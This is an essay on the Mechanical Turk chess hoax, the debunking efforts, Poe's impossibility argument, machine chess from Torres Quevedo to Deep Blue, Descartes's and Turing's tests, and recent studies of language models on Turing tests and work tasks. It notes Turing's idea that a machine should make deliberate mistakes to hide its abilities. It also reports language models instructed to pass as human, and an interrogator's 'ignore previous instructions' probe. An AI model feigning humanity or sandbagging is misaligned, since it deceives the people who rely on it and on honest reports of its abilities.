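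The operators were strong players, and Maelzel gave them a further advantage. The Turk usually played endgames, positions with only a few pieces left. Maelzel had seventeen of them in a little book, all of which could be won by whoever moved first, and the Turk always moved first. Mitchell also found the remains of a numbered brass dial in the back of the chest, with a rod through it, which would have let the exhibitor and operator signal to each other.

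Maelzel's best-known operator was William Schlumberger, a chess player from Alsace whom he had met in Paris. Mitchell says Schlumberger was over six feet tall. Allen writes that once, as Maelzel was bringing the Turk out from behind its curtain, a noise came from inside, "something between a rattle, a cough, and a sneeze". Maelzel pushed the machine back in alarm, then brought it out again and carried on.

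### A child, a wire or a man?

Kempelen never claimed to have built a machine that could think. He called the Turk a bagatelle and credited its marvellous effect to a bold idea and a lucky choice of means to produce the illusion. He did not explain the illusion, and admitting that there was one probably helped him, because people could agree that there was a trick and still look for it in the wrong place.

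Karl Gottlieb von Windisch, who published admiring letters about the Turk in 1783, assured readers that Kempelen did not shut one door as he opened another and that "the entire Automaton is seen at the same time uncovered". Willis refuted this with an engraving in Windisch's own book, based on one of Kempelen's drawings, that showed the chest turned round with two of its back doors closed. Windisch had combined several partial views into one complete view, as the order in which Kempelen opened the doors encouraged people to do.

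In a 1784 pamphlet, the English writer Philip Thicknesse claimed that Kempelen had hidden a small child in the chest, though that child would have had to beat most adults at chess. Thicknesse was right that a person was inside but wrong about the person's size.

Joseph Friedrich von Racknitz, a nobleman in Dresden, built a model to test his ideas and published the results in 1789. He worked out how the operator followed the game without seeing it. In his model, magnets in the chessmen acted on magnetized needles under the squares, and the operator repeated the moves on a board of his own by lamplight. But Racknitz placed the operator lying down behind the drawer, where only a very small person would fit.

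This mistake persisted for a long time. An English visitor, Thomas Collinson, met Racknitz and reported home that a thin, well-taught boy worked the machine. A later article in Encyclopaedia Britannica used his report to retract the encyclopedia's earlier praise of the chess player, but its author garbled the story and seems to have put the boy in the little casket that Kempelen consulted during games. Even the 1857 account repeats the error. According to Allen, the elder Mitchell had borrowed Racknitz's pamphlet from a friend. Mitchell could not read German, took the plates for pictures of Kempelen's machine, and concluded that Kempelen's operator had lain behind the drawer.

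The most instructive failed explanation comes from an anonymous "Oxford graduate", Gray (1819), in *Observations on the Automaton Chess Player*. Gray distinguished the force that moved the Turk's arm from the force that directed it, and he was sure that only a human being could supply the second. He rejected the most obvious answer, a person inside the chest, because the exhibitor let everyone examine the interior. He also ruled out a person in the next room, because Kempelen could not have rigged up the imperial palace. He concluded that the exhibitor must be guiding the arm with a wire or piece of catgut hardly thicker than a hair.

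Gray's method of elimination was valid, but he ruled out the correct explanation because of a display that the exhibitor had designed to make viewers do so. Willis ruled out the wire by observing that Maelzel was often far from the chest during a game while the Turk went on playing.

### Willis counts the moves

Willis first asked whether the clockwork did anything. He noticed that Maelzel displayed the machinery freely while it was still but shut the doors before it was supposed to move. Willis thought an inventor who had really built such a machine would want people to see at least some of it running. Maelzel also always opened the doors in the same order. If he had only wanted to show a stationary mechanism, the order would not have mattered and would sometimes have changed over many performances.

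His best evidence came from the key. A spring or weight stores a limited amount of work. Someone who winds it up can turn the key only until the spring is tight, and the more the machine has done since the last winding, the more turns the key will take. Willis kept count:

- The Turk once made 63 moves on a single winding.
- At other times Maelzel wound it again after seven moves, or after three.
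- Once, probably through inattention, he wound it twice without a single move in between.
- Each time, the key seemed to make the same number of turns.

The run of 63 moves would not by itself have proved that the winding was fake, since a large enough spring might have powered them all. But a spring that Maelzel had just wound could not have taken the same number of turns again. Willis concluded that the key turned freely and perhaps clicked against a ratchet to sound convincing, like the key of a child's toy watch.

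This proved that the key didn't power the Turk, but not that a man was inside. Willis supported the second claim with measured drawings, which showed that an adult of ordinary size could fit in the chest and move about as the doors opened. This was a real advance on earlier writers, who had suggested small boys. But Willis was wrong about how the operator played. He thought the operator sat up with his head and arm inside the figure, looked at the board through the cloth of the Turk's waistcoat, and moved the Turk's hand directly. He didn't know about the magnets, the second board or the pantograph.

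The American writer Edgar Allan Poe made the same mistake fifteen years later, after seeing the Turk in Richmond, Virginia. His essay *Maelzel's Chess-Player*, published in the Southern Literary Messenger in 1836, relied heavily on the Scottish physicist David Brewster, who had also placed the operator partly inside the figure. But Poe also made his own observations. He pointed out that the Turk did not move at regular intervals, although a maker could easily have arranged this by limiting the opponent's time. He also noticed that it rolled its eyes and shook its head only when its next move was obvious. A designer who wanted the Turk to look thoughtful would have had it do this when the move was difficult, but an operator working out a difficult move would have been too busy to roll the eyes.

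Poe also described an experiment at Maelzel's shows, where the opponent sat at a separate table and Maelzel repeated each move on the Turk's board. Poe had noticed that the Turk's left shoulder stirred slightly about two seconds before its arm moved. If the opponent took back his move just after the shoulder stirred, the arm stayed still, even though Maelzel had his back to the opponent and had changed nothing on the Turk's board. Poe inferred that somebody other than Maelzel could see the opponent's table. This is hard to reconcile with Mitchell's account, in which the operator could follow the game only by the discs. The operator may have heard the opponent speak, or Poe may have embellished the story.

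### Exposure without effect

Some investigators did better by watching the people instead of the machine. The *Britannica* article's writer had caught a travelling showman in Scotland with a figure that appeared to write. The figure sometimes wrote well and sometimes badly, but it never wrote when both exhibitors were in view. The investigator insisted on seeing the two men together and threatened to tell the whole town. The chief exhibitor then admitted in private that his companion directed the figure from behind a screen.

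Poe used the same approach on Schlumberger, who travelled everywhere with Maelzel, had no obvious job except packing and unpacking the Turk, and was never visible while it played. When Schlumberger fell ill on an earlier visit to Richmond, Maelzel cancelled the chess. Poe could infer from this, without understanding the mechanism, that Schlumberger was probably the hidden player.

By then two boys had discovered the hidden operator. In May 1827, during a heatwave in Baltimore, they climbed onto the roof of a shed that overlooked the space behind Maelzel's curtain. At the end of a performance Maelzel rolled the Turk back, opened a shutter for air and lifted the top off the chest, and Schlumberger climbed out in his shirtsleeves. One boy told his father, and on 1 June the *Baltimore Gazette* published the story.

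The story made little difference. Maelzel denied it, and the *National Intelligencer* in Washington suggested that he had planted it himself as publicity. Allen thought people had decided that two boys could not have discovered a secret that had puzzled mathematicians and monarchs.

Robert Gilmor, a Baltimore merchant, wrote in his diary that he could not believe in a hidden man because that would be "a contemptible trick", unworthy of the inventor, and because Maelzel's mechanical trumpeter and rope dancers were beautiful pieces of work. Those machines were genuine, as was the flute player that Vaucanson exhibited beside his duck. Gilmor later changed his mind about the hidden man. In *The Chess Automaton*, the English chess writer George Walker thought that disappointed audiences had another reason to keep quiet, since complaining would mean admitting they had been fooled.

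Other exhibitors copied the idea. An inventor named Walker built a rival chess player in the 1820s, which Maelzel tried to buy. Decades later, Cornhill Magazine's *The Automaton Chess-Player* described another at Sydenham in London. The writer won his only game against the machine and thought it fairly obvious where the human player was hiding.

### "By mind, and by nothing else"

Many of these critics also made an argument that did not require examining the Turk. After the affair in Scotland, the *Britannica* author suspected fraud in every automaton that seemed capable of "varying their motions according to circumstances". Gray thought it "absolutely impossible" for a mechanism to show the intelligence of a reasoning agent. Before presenting his evidence about the key, Willis ruled out a pure machine, arguing that mechanical movements are limited and uniform and cannot meet the changing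 circumstances of a chess game. Descartes's action test rests on a similar idea, though he had called such a machine only morally impossible.

Poe worked the argument out most fully. He compared the Turk with the calculating engine that the English mathematician Charles Babbage had designed to compute and print tables. His reasoning goes like this:

1. In a calculation, the second step follows necessarily from the data, the third from the second, and so on to the end.
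2. A maker can therefore arrange wheels that go through the same steps.
3. In chess, no move follows necessarily from the one before. Different spectators of the same game would advise different moves.
4. Even if the machine's own moves were fixed in advance, the opponent's free choices would interrupt them.
5. So no arrangement of wheels can play chess, and a mind must be directing the Turk.

He thought this conclusion was "susceptible of a mathematical demonstration, a priori", meaning that one could prove it without observing the machine.

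The conclusion about the Turk was true, which made the argument look better than it was, but the third step fails. The rules of chess allow many moves in most positions, but a player can still have his own rule for choosing one. Suppose he numbers the squares and, of the pieces that can legally move, always moves the one on the lowest-numbered square to the lowest-numbered square it can reach. He will play terribly, but the position will determine his move as strictly as figures determine their sum.

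Such a rule is a mathematical function. If S is the set of all possible positions and M the set of all moves, the function f assigns to each position s in S one legal move f(s) in M. The spectators in Poe's example use different functions.

The fourth step goes wrong in a related way. Nobody can list the machine's moves before the game, because they depend on the opponent's choices, but the machine doesn't need a list, just as Pascal's adding machine didn't. It needs a way to register the new position and use it to determine the next move. Programmers call this conditional branching. The Boylston Chess Club (2011) identifies it as, in effect, the feature that Poe thought would put a genuine chess machine so far above Babbage's engine. Babbage lost two games to the Turk and was sure it was a hoax, but he came to expect real game-playing machines, according to the Library of America (2018).

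The Turk's own show included an example. After the game, a spectator could put a knight on any square, and the Turk would move it round the board, touching every square once. The operator had a chart of a closed loop through all 64 squares, each a knight's move from the next. He could start anywhere on the loop and follow it round, which made the Turk look as if it were responding to circumstances. Gray wrongly supposed that machinery alone performed this part of the show, though a machine could have done it with a table of 64 entries.

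Poe also argued that a real chess machine "would always win", whereas the Turk sometimes lost. He thought the principle that let a machine play one game could be extended to let it win every game. But the lowest-number rule shows that a machine can play and lose. No principle could make a machine win every game, because if two such machines played each other, at least one would not win.

### A rook, two kings and no operator

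The Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres Quevedo built the first genuine chess-playing automaton in 1912. It played only one kind of endgame. The machine had a king and a rook, and its human opponent had a king, which could move as it liked. Electrical contacts under the board registered where the opponent's king was, and electromagnets carried out the reply. The game began with the rook standing between the two kings. From there the machine followed rules that amount to these:

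1. If the opposing king is on the rook's side of the board, the rook moves away to the other side.
2. Otherwise, if the opposing king is more than one row from the rook, the rook moves one row towards it.
3. Otherwise, if the two kings are more than two rows apart, the machine's king moves one row closer.
4. Otherwise the machine goes by how many columns apart the kings are. If the number is odd, the rook moves one square sideways. If it is even, the machine's king moves one column towards the other king. If it is zero, the rook moves forward one row and gives check.

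These rules drive the lone king to the edge of the board and checkmate it, though not always in the fewest moves. Three pieces can stand on a chessboard in almost 250,000 ways, but a handful of conditions was enough to deal with every position that came up. Torres Quevedo's machine varied its operations in response to its opponent's moves, which Willis had thought only intellect could do.

Critics could still have said that a rook ending is a special case, because a short set of rules happens to solve it. Nobody has found a short set of rules for winning a whole game. In 1950 the American mathematician Claude Shannon showed in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* how a machine could do without one, by working out the consequences of its moves. In outline:

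1. The machine lists its legal moves, the opponent's possible replies to each, its own answers to those, and so on to a chosen depth.
2. It gives each final position a score. Shannon suggested nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight and one for a pawn, with small adjustments for things like freedom of movement. The machine subtracts the opponent's total from its own.
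3. It works backwards. Where the opponent is to move, it assumes he will choose the lowest score. Where it is to move itself, it chooses the highest.
4. It plays the move with the best result.

For example, suppose the machine has two possible moves and looks only one reply ahead. After the first move, the opponent's replies leave the machine either three points ahead or six behind. After the second, they leave it one point ahead or level. The opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the machine, so the first move is worth −6 and the second 0. The machine therefore plays the second, although the first offered the chance of a bigger gain.

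If the machine could search to the end of every game, it would play perfectly and would need only wins, draws and losses, not points. Shannon estimated that a player has about 30 legal moves at a time, so a move and a reply give roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 such pairs gives 1,000^40, or 10^120, possible games. A machine that checked a million of them every second would need more than 10^100 years to choose its first move. Poe had claimed that winning every game would be no harder in principle than winning one. He was nearly right about the principle of search, but in practice winning every game is enormously harder.

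Machine chess became strong because programmers found ways to search less and engineers built faster computers. The most important shortcut, alpha-beta pruning, works because one good reply is enough to refute a move. In the example, if the machine has already found that its second move guarantees 0, it can drop the first move as soon as it finds a reply that leads to −6, without examining the other replies. With 30 moves at each turn, a search four moves deep reaches 30^4, or 810,000, final positions. If the machine happens to examine the best moves first, pruning cuts this to about 1,800. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could examine some 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

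Some people kept making Poe's argument after machines had disproved it. In 1939, 27 years after Torres Quevedo built his automaton, Evans wrote that "no machine could possibly be constructed to imitate the human mind" at chess.

### Poe as a warning

The American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), in *Mechanical Turk (example)*, uses Poe to warn people about their sense of what is impossible. He calls Poe's comparison of chess with algebra "amazingly sophisticated" for its time, because it identifies the rapid branching of possible moves that makes chess hard to compute, but adds that it is "still entirely wrong." In another essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he observes that people who call something impossible seldom have a strict proof.

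Yudkowsky also uses Poe and Shannon to draw a lesson for people who want to build things. Shannon knew how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power, though a practical machine that could beat the world champion took another 47 years. Poe couldn't have written the program even for an infinitely fast computer, because he didn't understand what kind of work choosing a move involves. Yudkowsky thinks anyone in Poe's position is confused about the problem itself, and faster hardware won't help. A character in Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, a dialogue about an idealized method of prediction, tells such people, "you're Poe in 1833, not Shannon in 1950", though Poe's essay dates from 1836.

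This is a good test for chess, but it is less clear how to apply it to conversation. Developers of language models did have a program, as Yudkowsky requires, but it was a training procedure, not a set of rules for replying. They did not first have to clear up their confusion about what replying involves, and they still only partly understand how the resulting systems reply.

Poe is an easy example to pick in hindsight. He was right that the chess machine he saw hid a person, and nobody in 1836 could have built a mechanical chess player small enough to fit in its chest. But he was wrong to claim a proof that covered every possible mechanism.

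Some impossibility arguments are stronger than Poe's. Willis made one about the key, claiming that a spring already wound tight can't take another full winding. He could check this by counting turns, because he had identified a constraint that any clockwork must obey. Poe never identified anything in a mechanism that would prevent it from giving different answers to different positions.

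## How did Descartes's test reach Turing, and do present AI systems pass it?

In June 1949 the British neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson gave a lecture, *The Mind of Mechanical Man*, at the Royal College of Surgeons of England. Journalists had started calling the new electronic computers brains, and Jefferson used Descartes's *Discourse* to explain why he disagreed. Abramson (2011), in *Descartes' influence on Turing*, quotes the passage at length. Jefferson retold Descartes's remarks about the parrot, the mechanical monkey and the machine that cries out when touched. He paraphrased both tests, kept the phrase "morally impossible", and suggested a comparison with Karel Čapek's robots.

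Jefferson shared Descartes's low estimate of machines but not his dualism. He thought minds were physical, but he still expected computers to fail the language test because he believed physicists underrated the "variety, flexibility, and complexity of nervous mechanisms".

Alan Turing, who was then working with the computer at Manchester, owned a preprint of the lecture. Scholars already knew that he had drawn a line in coloured pencil beside a passage about emotion that he quoted in his 1950 paper. In the archive at King's College, Cambridge, Abramson found a second line beside the paraphrase of Descartes, which Turing had drawn so hard that the dent goes through five pages.

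Abramson concludes that the passage at least helped Turing settle on his test and may have given him the whole idea. The weaker claim is more likely, because Turing didn't need Descartes for the guessing game. In a 1948 report, a year before the lecture, he had already described a game in which a chess player must guess whether his opponent is a poor human player or a set of rules that someone is working through on paper. Jefferson's paraphrase could have led him to replace chess with a better subject, conversation about anything.

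### What Turing changed

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) begins with a party game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead him. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He offered this question as a replacement for "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, points out that one dictionary definition of "machine" at the time contrasted it with anything that has life, consciousness and will, which made the answer to the original question no by definition.

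Turing changes the details of the game during the paper. Gonçalves counts four pairings of players, including one machine imitating another, and argues that Turing meant the game mainly as a thought experiment. But Turing wrote that the only satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. People often treat this prediction as the pass mark, although Turing didn't propose it as one.

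Descartes's language test and Turing's test both allow any topic and judge a machine by how flexibly it converses. Descartes asked only for suitable answers, which a machine could give while admitting that it was a machine. In Turing's test, however, the machine has to pass for a person, so it must hide its strengths as well as its weaknesses. Turing expected it to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, since multiplying large numbers instantly would give it away.

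The two men also drew different conclusions from failure. Descartes thought it showed that a creature had no reason at all. Turing conceded that a machine might do something that should be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, so it could lose the game and still think. Turing's position is better, for the same reasons that count against Descartes's conclusion about animals.

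### One machine for every job

Descartes's estimate depended on the premise that organs need a particular disposition for each action. Pascal's adding machine showed this was false for sums. In 1936 Turing showed how general the exception was by describing a single machine that could do the work of any other machine of its kind.

He first defined a very simple sort of machine. It has a paper tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a small number of internal states. A fixed table tells it what to do for each combination of state and symbol, such as "in state 2, if the square holds a 1, write 0, move left and go to state 5". A machine with one table might add numbers, and a machine with another might sort them. Turing then designed a universal machine, whose own table never changes. Someone writes another machine's table on its tape, in code, along with that machine's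 starting data. The universal machine works as follows:

1. It looks up, on its tape, the state the imitated machine is in and the symbol it is reading.
2. It searches the coded table for the instruction that fits this combination.
3. It carries out the instruction on the part of the tape that stands for the other machine's tape, and records the new state.
4. It goes back to the beginning and repeats the process.

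In 1996 the mathematician Yurii Rogozhin found such a machine that needs only 22 instructions. With enough tape and time, those 22 dispositions suffice to compute anything a computer can.

A defender of Descartes could fairly reply that the tape is part of the machine, so a new program is a new disposition of organs. But Descartes's estimate still fails, because marks on a tape are easy to add and the machine can write them itself. It can thus acquire dispositions that its maker never installed. In this respect, the universal machine is a better candidate for a "universal instrument" than anything Descartes knew.

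But Turing also proved in the same paper that no machine of this kind can answer certain questions about what such machines will do. Some critics took this to show that people have an ability machines lack. Turing answered that nobody had proved people free of such limits, and that people make mistakes. A more practical problem is that the universal machine can converse only if somebody gives it a program for conversing, and the proof that the machine is universal doesn't guarantee that such a program exists or that anyone could find it.

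In a 1951 letter that Gonçalves prints, Turing wrote that any attempt to draw a sharp line between what machines and brains can do would fail. He thought the difference was "largely a quantitative matter". He added that a thinking machine might need more storage than people would ever have, or that they might have the storage and never find the program. Like Descartes's view that machines could not think, Turing's view that they could was therefore an estimate.

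Turing thought a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits would be enough to play the imitation game well. LLaMa-3.1-405B, a language model that has since played it, has 405 billion adjustable numbers. At 16 binary digits each, they take up about 6.5 × 10^12 binary digits, some 6,500 times Turing's figure. His storage estimate was therefore far off, and his date was off by about 25 years. Descartes was further off than Turing, because he thought no practical number of dispositions would be enough.

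### Can a machine do anything its maker didn't order?

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a programmable calculating machine that Babbage had designed but never completed. She wrote that it "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what we know how to order it to do. Abramson observes that Descartes's reasoning leads naturally to this objection. If a machine's dispositions are fixed when its maker builds it, anything suitable it does must come from the maker.

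One of Turing's replies was that machines often surprised him. This is weak, as he half admitted, because his surprise may have come only from careless calculation. His better reply was to propose a machine that learns. He suggested building a simple "child-machine" and educating it, partly with rewards and punishments, instead of programming an adult mind. Its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". The proposal combined two of La Mettrie's ambitions, to educate an ape and to build an automaton.

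Abramson thinks Turing was committed to the view that, whatever the interrogator decides, a machine thinks only if even someone who has studied its program can't predict its behaviour. Surprising people who don't know the program isn't enough. If a composer hid her own symphonies in a computer and died without telling anyone, the output would astonish people, but the computer would have originated nothing.

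This explains why Turing would have rejected a machine full of prepared answers. But it is doubtful that all thinking must be unpredictable. If neuroscientists learned to predict everything a woman was about to say, she would still be thinking. Unpredictability is also weak evidence of thought, since nobody can predict next month's weather either.

Lovelace's original objection has little force against language models, since their developers don't specify each reply. We usually credit people with their own remarks even though they didn't choose their genes or upbringing, so a model's replies could be its own even if everything it does follows from its program, its training text and the messages it receives.

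In a lecture of about 1951, Turing warned that a teacher could cheat by arranging a machine's experiences so that it built up a structure the teacher had planned. He considered this almost as bad as "having a man inside the machine".

### Five minutes with a stranger

The cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the game much as people usually understand Turing to have described it. They had released their first results in March 2025, and later added a longer version. They recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each round went like this:

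1. The interrogator opens a split screen and starts two typed conversations, one with another participant and one with an AI system. Both try to convince him that they are human.
2. They chat for up to five minutes. The program delays the AI's messages so that they don't arrive suspiciously fast.
3. The interrogator chooses the one he thinks is human and gives his reasons.

Some models received only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, with some background about the game and recent news. Others also received instructions to adopt the "persona" of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table shows the share of rounds in which interrogators picked the AI over the real person. Interrogators who could not tell the difference should pick the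 AI about 50% of the time.

| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

ELIZA's low score suggests that the interrogators could spot a weak machine. Without it, a result near 50% might mean only that they were guessing at random. With the persona, GPT-4.5 did better than the people it competed against in both groups. In the later experiment, 205 Prolific participants had to talk for a full fifteen minutes, three times as long as before, but GPT-5 still won 59% of its rounds and LLaMa 56%, while ELIZA won 17%.

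The persona made a large difference. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how on their own. Kabbach (2025) had argued in *Normality and the Turing Test* that language models were unlikely to pass, because passing Turing's test takes ordinary intelligence, including ordinary mistakes, while developers train their models to be exceptionally good. He was right about how the models usually behave, but he underestimated how easily a page of instructions could change it.

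Gonçalves argues that nobody has ever run a real Turing test, because Turing ruled out preparing a machine specially for the game. On that view, giving a model a persona is similar to hiding a person inside the machine. Turing's text doesn't support a rule that strict. He did dislike coaching, but in his 1950 paper he also wrote of giving the computer "an appropriate programme" and of programming a machine to make mistakes on purpose. A persona also helps a model much less than a hidden operator would. It describes what sort of person the model should be, but the model still has to compose every reply to a stranger whose questions nobody has seen.

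The interrogators made the test easier than it might have been. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Those who typed something bizarre, or told the model to ignore its previous instructions, were right most often. Jones and Bergen suggest trying experts, cash incentives and conversations lasting hours. These would be harder tests than Turing's, which specified average interrogators. Descartes's language test, which covers anything anyone might say, is also harder than Turing's.

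Researchers have begun to make the imitation game harder. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (*Who are you?*, 2026) tested whether a system with access to ten years of one author's private messages could impersonate that author to friends and colleagues. The interrogators preferred the real author to the system in 13 of 20 rounds, and preferred the system to a human friend doing an impression in 7 of 10. Neither result differs reliably from chance, but so few rounds could have revealed only a very large difference. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap between humans*, 2026) went beyond conversation to tasks such as captioning pictures and estimating colours. They ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and ten AI judges.

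### Passing for human and answering the sense

A system can do well on Turing's test and badly on Descartes's, or the reverse. ELIZA won almost a quarter of its rounds, partly because some interrogators thought no AI would be so rude or sarcastic. It would fail Descartes's language test within minutes, since it mostly turns a remark back on the speaker. GPT-4.5 without a persona lost most of its rounds, but Descartes asked only for good answers, and an answer can be good even if it sounds like a machine's.

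Present language models meet Descartes's outward standard in written conversation. They reply suitably to remarks that nobody has made before, on almost any subject, and they do it better than the dullest people can. They also pass one of Cordemoy's tests. If someone tells a model that "lamp" will mean "river" for the rest of the conversation, it can go on to discuss fishing in a lamp. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025), in *Can Machines Philosophize?*, say that language models appear to do what Descartes called "not conceivable". No finite number of conversations can establish that a model or a person would answer everything.

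Carchidi denies that the models use language in the Cartesian sense. He looks for the three features that Chomsky took from Descartes and Cordemoy, and finds each one missing or weak.

His first complaint is that a model is controlled by stimuli, the text it receives. It cannot decide to say nothing or to start a conversation unless someone has instructed it to. In his view, adding some randomness to the choice of words doesn't free it, because the process still follows its program.

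He grants that models can combine words without limit, but calls this only "weak" unboundedness. People use language to express thoughts, and he doubts that a model has any to express. He cites evidence that models don't learn language as people do. In one experiment, small models learned artificial languages with rules unlike those of any human language, though less efficiently than they learned real ones. Other researchers found the models' judgements of grammar unstable, and a third group replied that people and models had faced different tasks.

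Finally, he thinks the models' replies are appropriate only in the sense of serving a purpose. Developers train chatbots on people's ratings until the replies suit the users, much as Descartes's magpie greeted its mistress in the hope of a titbit. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Descartes could dismiss the magpie's greeting as tied to one occasion and one desire, whereas a chatbot's training affects its replies on every subject without singling out any particular reply. Children also learn what is appropriate partly from how others react.

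The complaint about stimuli is the most serious, and part of it concerns how people set the models up. A programmer can run a model continuously and let it decide when to write and when to keep quiet. Carchidi would answer that the model is then following the programmer's instructions. But if any instruction disqualifies a model, no behaviour could count in its favour, and he says that looking for Cartesian creativity in machines that people direct is "nearly self-defeating". His argument also requires human speech to be uncaused. The evidence for this is that nobody can predict what people will say, but unpredictable things can have causes.

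So his argument identifies a difference between a person who speaks up unasked and a chatbot that waits for a message. But it doesn't show that the chatbot fails the language test as Descartes stated it, because Descartes asked for answers to what people say in the machine's presence, and a person who answers a question is responding to a stimulus too.

If the models pass, they challenge Descartes's claim that no machine could. Abramson rules out treating a talking machine as a rare accident, because whoever can build one can copy it, and talking machines may then outnumber people. Gunderson thought Descartes would sooner have said that God had kindly given the machine a soul than admit that we have none. Either response would be consistent, but we could no longer use the language test to tell people from machines.

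### Paid work and strange kitchens

Descartes's test has two parts, conversation and action. Carchidi reports that Mahowald and colleagues distinguish knowing the rules and regularities of a language from being able to use it in real situations. They warn against assuming that whoever is good at language is good at thought. The action test avoids that assumption by testing what a thing can do.

One way to measure this is to give AI systems jobs that people have been paid to do. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects, including architectural drawings, video animations, small games and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional about eleven and a half hours. An AI agent, a system that can take many steps on a computer by itself, receives the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then judge whether a reasonable client would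 accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its model Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task a model can manage. It times skilled people on each task, has the model try the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. If t is the time a task takes a person, the model's chance of success is roughly

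P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where b is how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's "time horizon". When t equals h, P is one half. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, most of them in software. In March 2025 it had been about an hour. METR found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

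A 27-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work reliably for 27 hours. If b is 1, the same model would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person 27/4 hours, or a little under seven. Even so, the improvement is hard to reconcile with the idea that each new action needs its own arrangement of parts, because nobody at these companies built a separate mechanism for each freelance project.

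Both measures leave out most of what Descartes had in mind, because work on a computer doesn't involve handling objects. The best comparison is with a robot in a home it hasn't seen before. *π0.5*, published by the American company Physical Intelligence in April 2025, describes a model that controls wheeled robots with two arms. The company trained the model on data from about a hundred homes, along with pictures, text and recordings of other robots. It then tested the robots in homes whose layout and contents were new to them, on chores such as putting dishes in the sink or tidying a bedroom. The robots could often carry out chores that lasted ten minutes or more.

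They also had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, and sometimes a robot's own arm hid the spill it was supposed to wipe. Occasionally a robot opened and closed the same drawer several times while putting things away, much as the digger wasp kept inspecting her burrow. But the wasp repeated her routine in response to one particular disturbance, while the robot could complete the same chore in other kitchens. Its mistake shows that it lost track of what it was doing, which also happens to people, though less often with a task this simple.

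### When a clever machine fails at something easy

Descartes inferred from a machine's uneven skill that it acts without knowledge. Two 2025 papers made similar arguments about language models, based on experiments rather than on examples like his clocks and swallows.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave puzzles to "reasoning" models, which write out their working at length before they answer. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a pile of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so seven discs need 127 moves and ten need 1,023. The models managed the smaller piles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Telling them the procedure in advance hardly helped. As the puzzles neared that size, the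 models also began to write less working, although they had room for more.

The finding closest to Descartes's argument was that the models performed unevenly across puzzles. One model could make around a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi before going wrong, but only about four in a river-crossing puzzle with a much shorter solution. The researchers suspected that it had seen more examples of the Tower of Hanoi in training.

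Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote with an AI model. He pointed out that the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so the models could not have solved them. He also argued that a full list of moves for the larger towers would exceed the models' limit on answer length. When he asked instead for a short program to print the moves, models could write one. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested both objections in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). The models solved very large river-crossing puzzles when a solution existed, but they still struggled with towers of about eight discs, even when they could give the moves in instalments. The original experiment had therefore exaggerated a real failure.

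We should also expect a sudden collapse from a system that understands the procedure but occasionally slips. Suppose it gets each move right 99.9% of the time, and one error ruins the answer. Its chance of solving a tower of seven discs, which takes 127 moves, is 0.999^127, or 88%. With the same accuracy per move, its chance is 36% for ten discs and under 2% for twelve, which take 4,095 moves. Later in 2025, Meyerson and colleagues used this insight to solve a tower of twenty discs in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They had a language model decide one move at a time, took a vote among several attempts at each, and made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

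More importantly, few people could write out the thousand or so moves for a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi by hand without an error. The puzzle therefore doesn't support Descartes's argument, which requires a task that a machine fails and even the dullest person can do.

Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues looked for failures of that more telling kind in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They argue that a short exam can test a student's understanding because people tend to misunderstand a subject in a limited number of familiar ways, and a good examiner chooses questions that catch those. A student who answers them all correctly has probably understood. If a machine can misunderstand in ways no person would, it may answer every question correctly and still not have the concept. The researchers call this false appearance of understanding a potemkin, after the sham villages that a Russian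 minister is supposed to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

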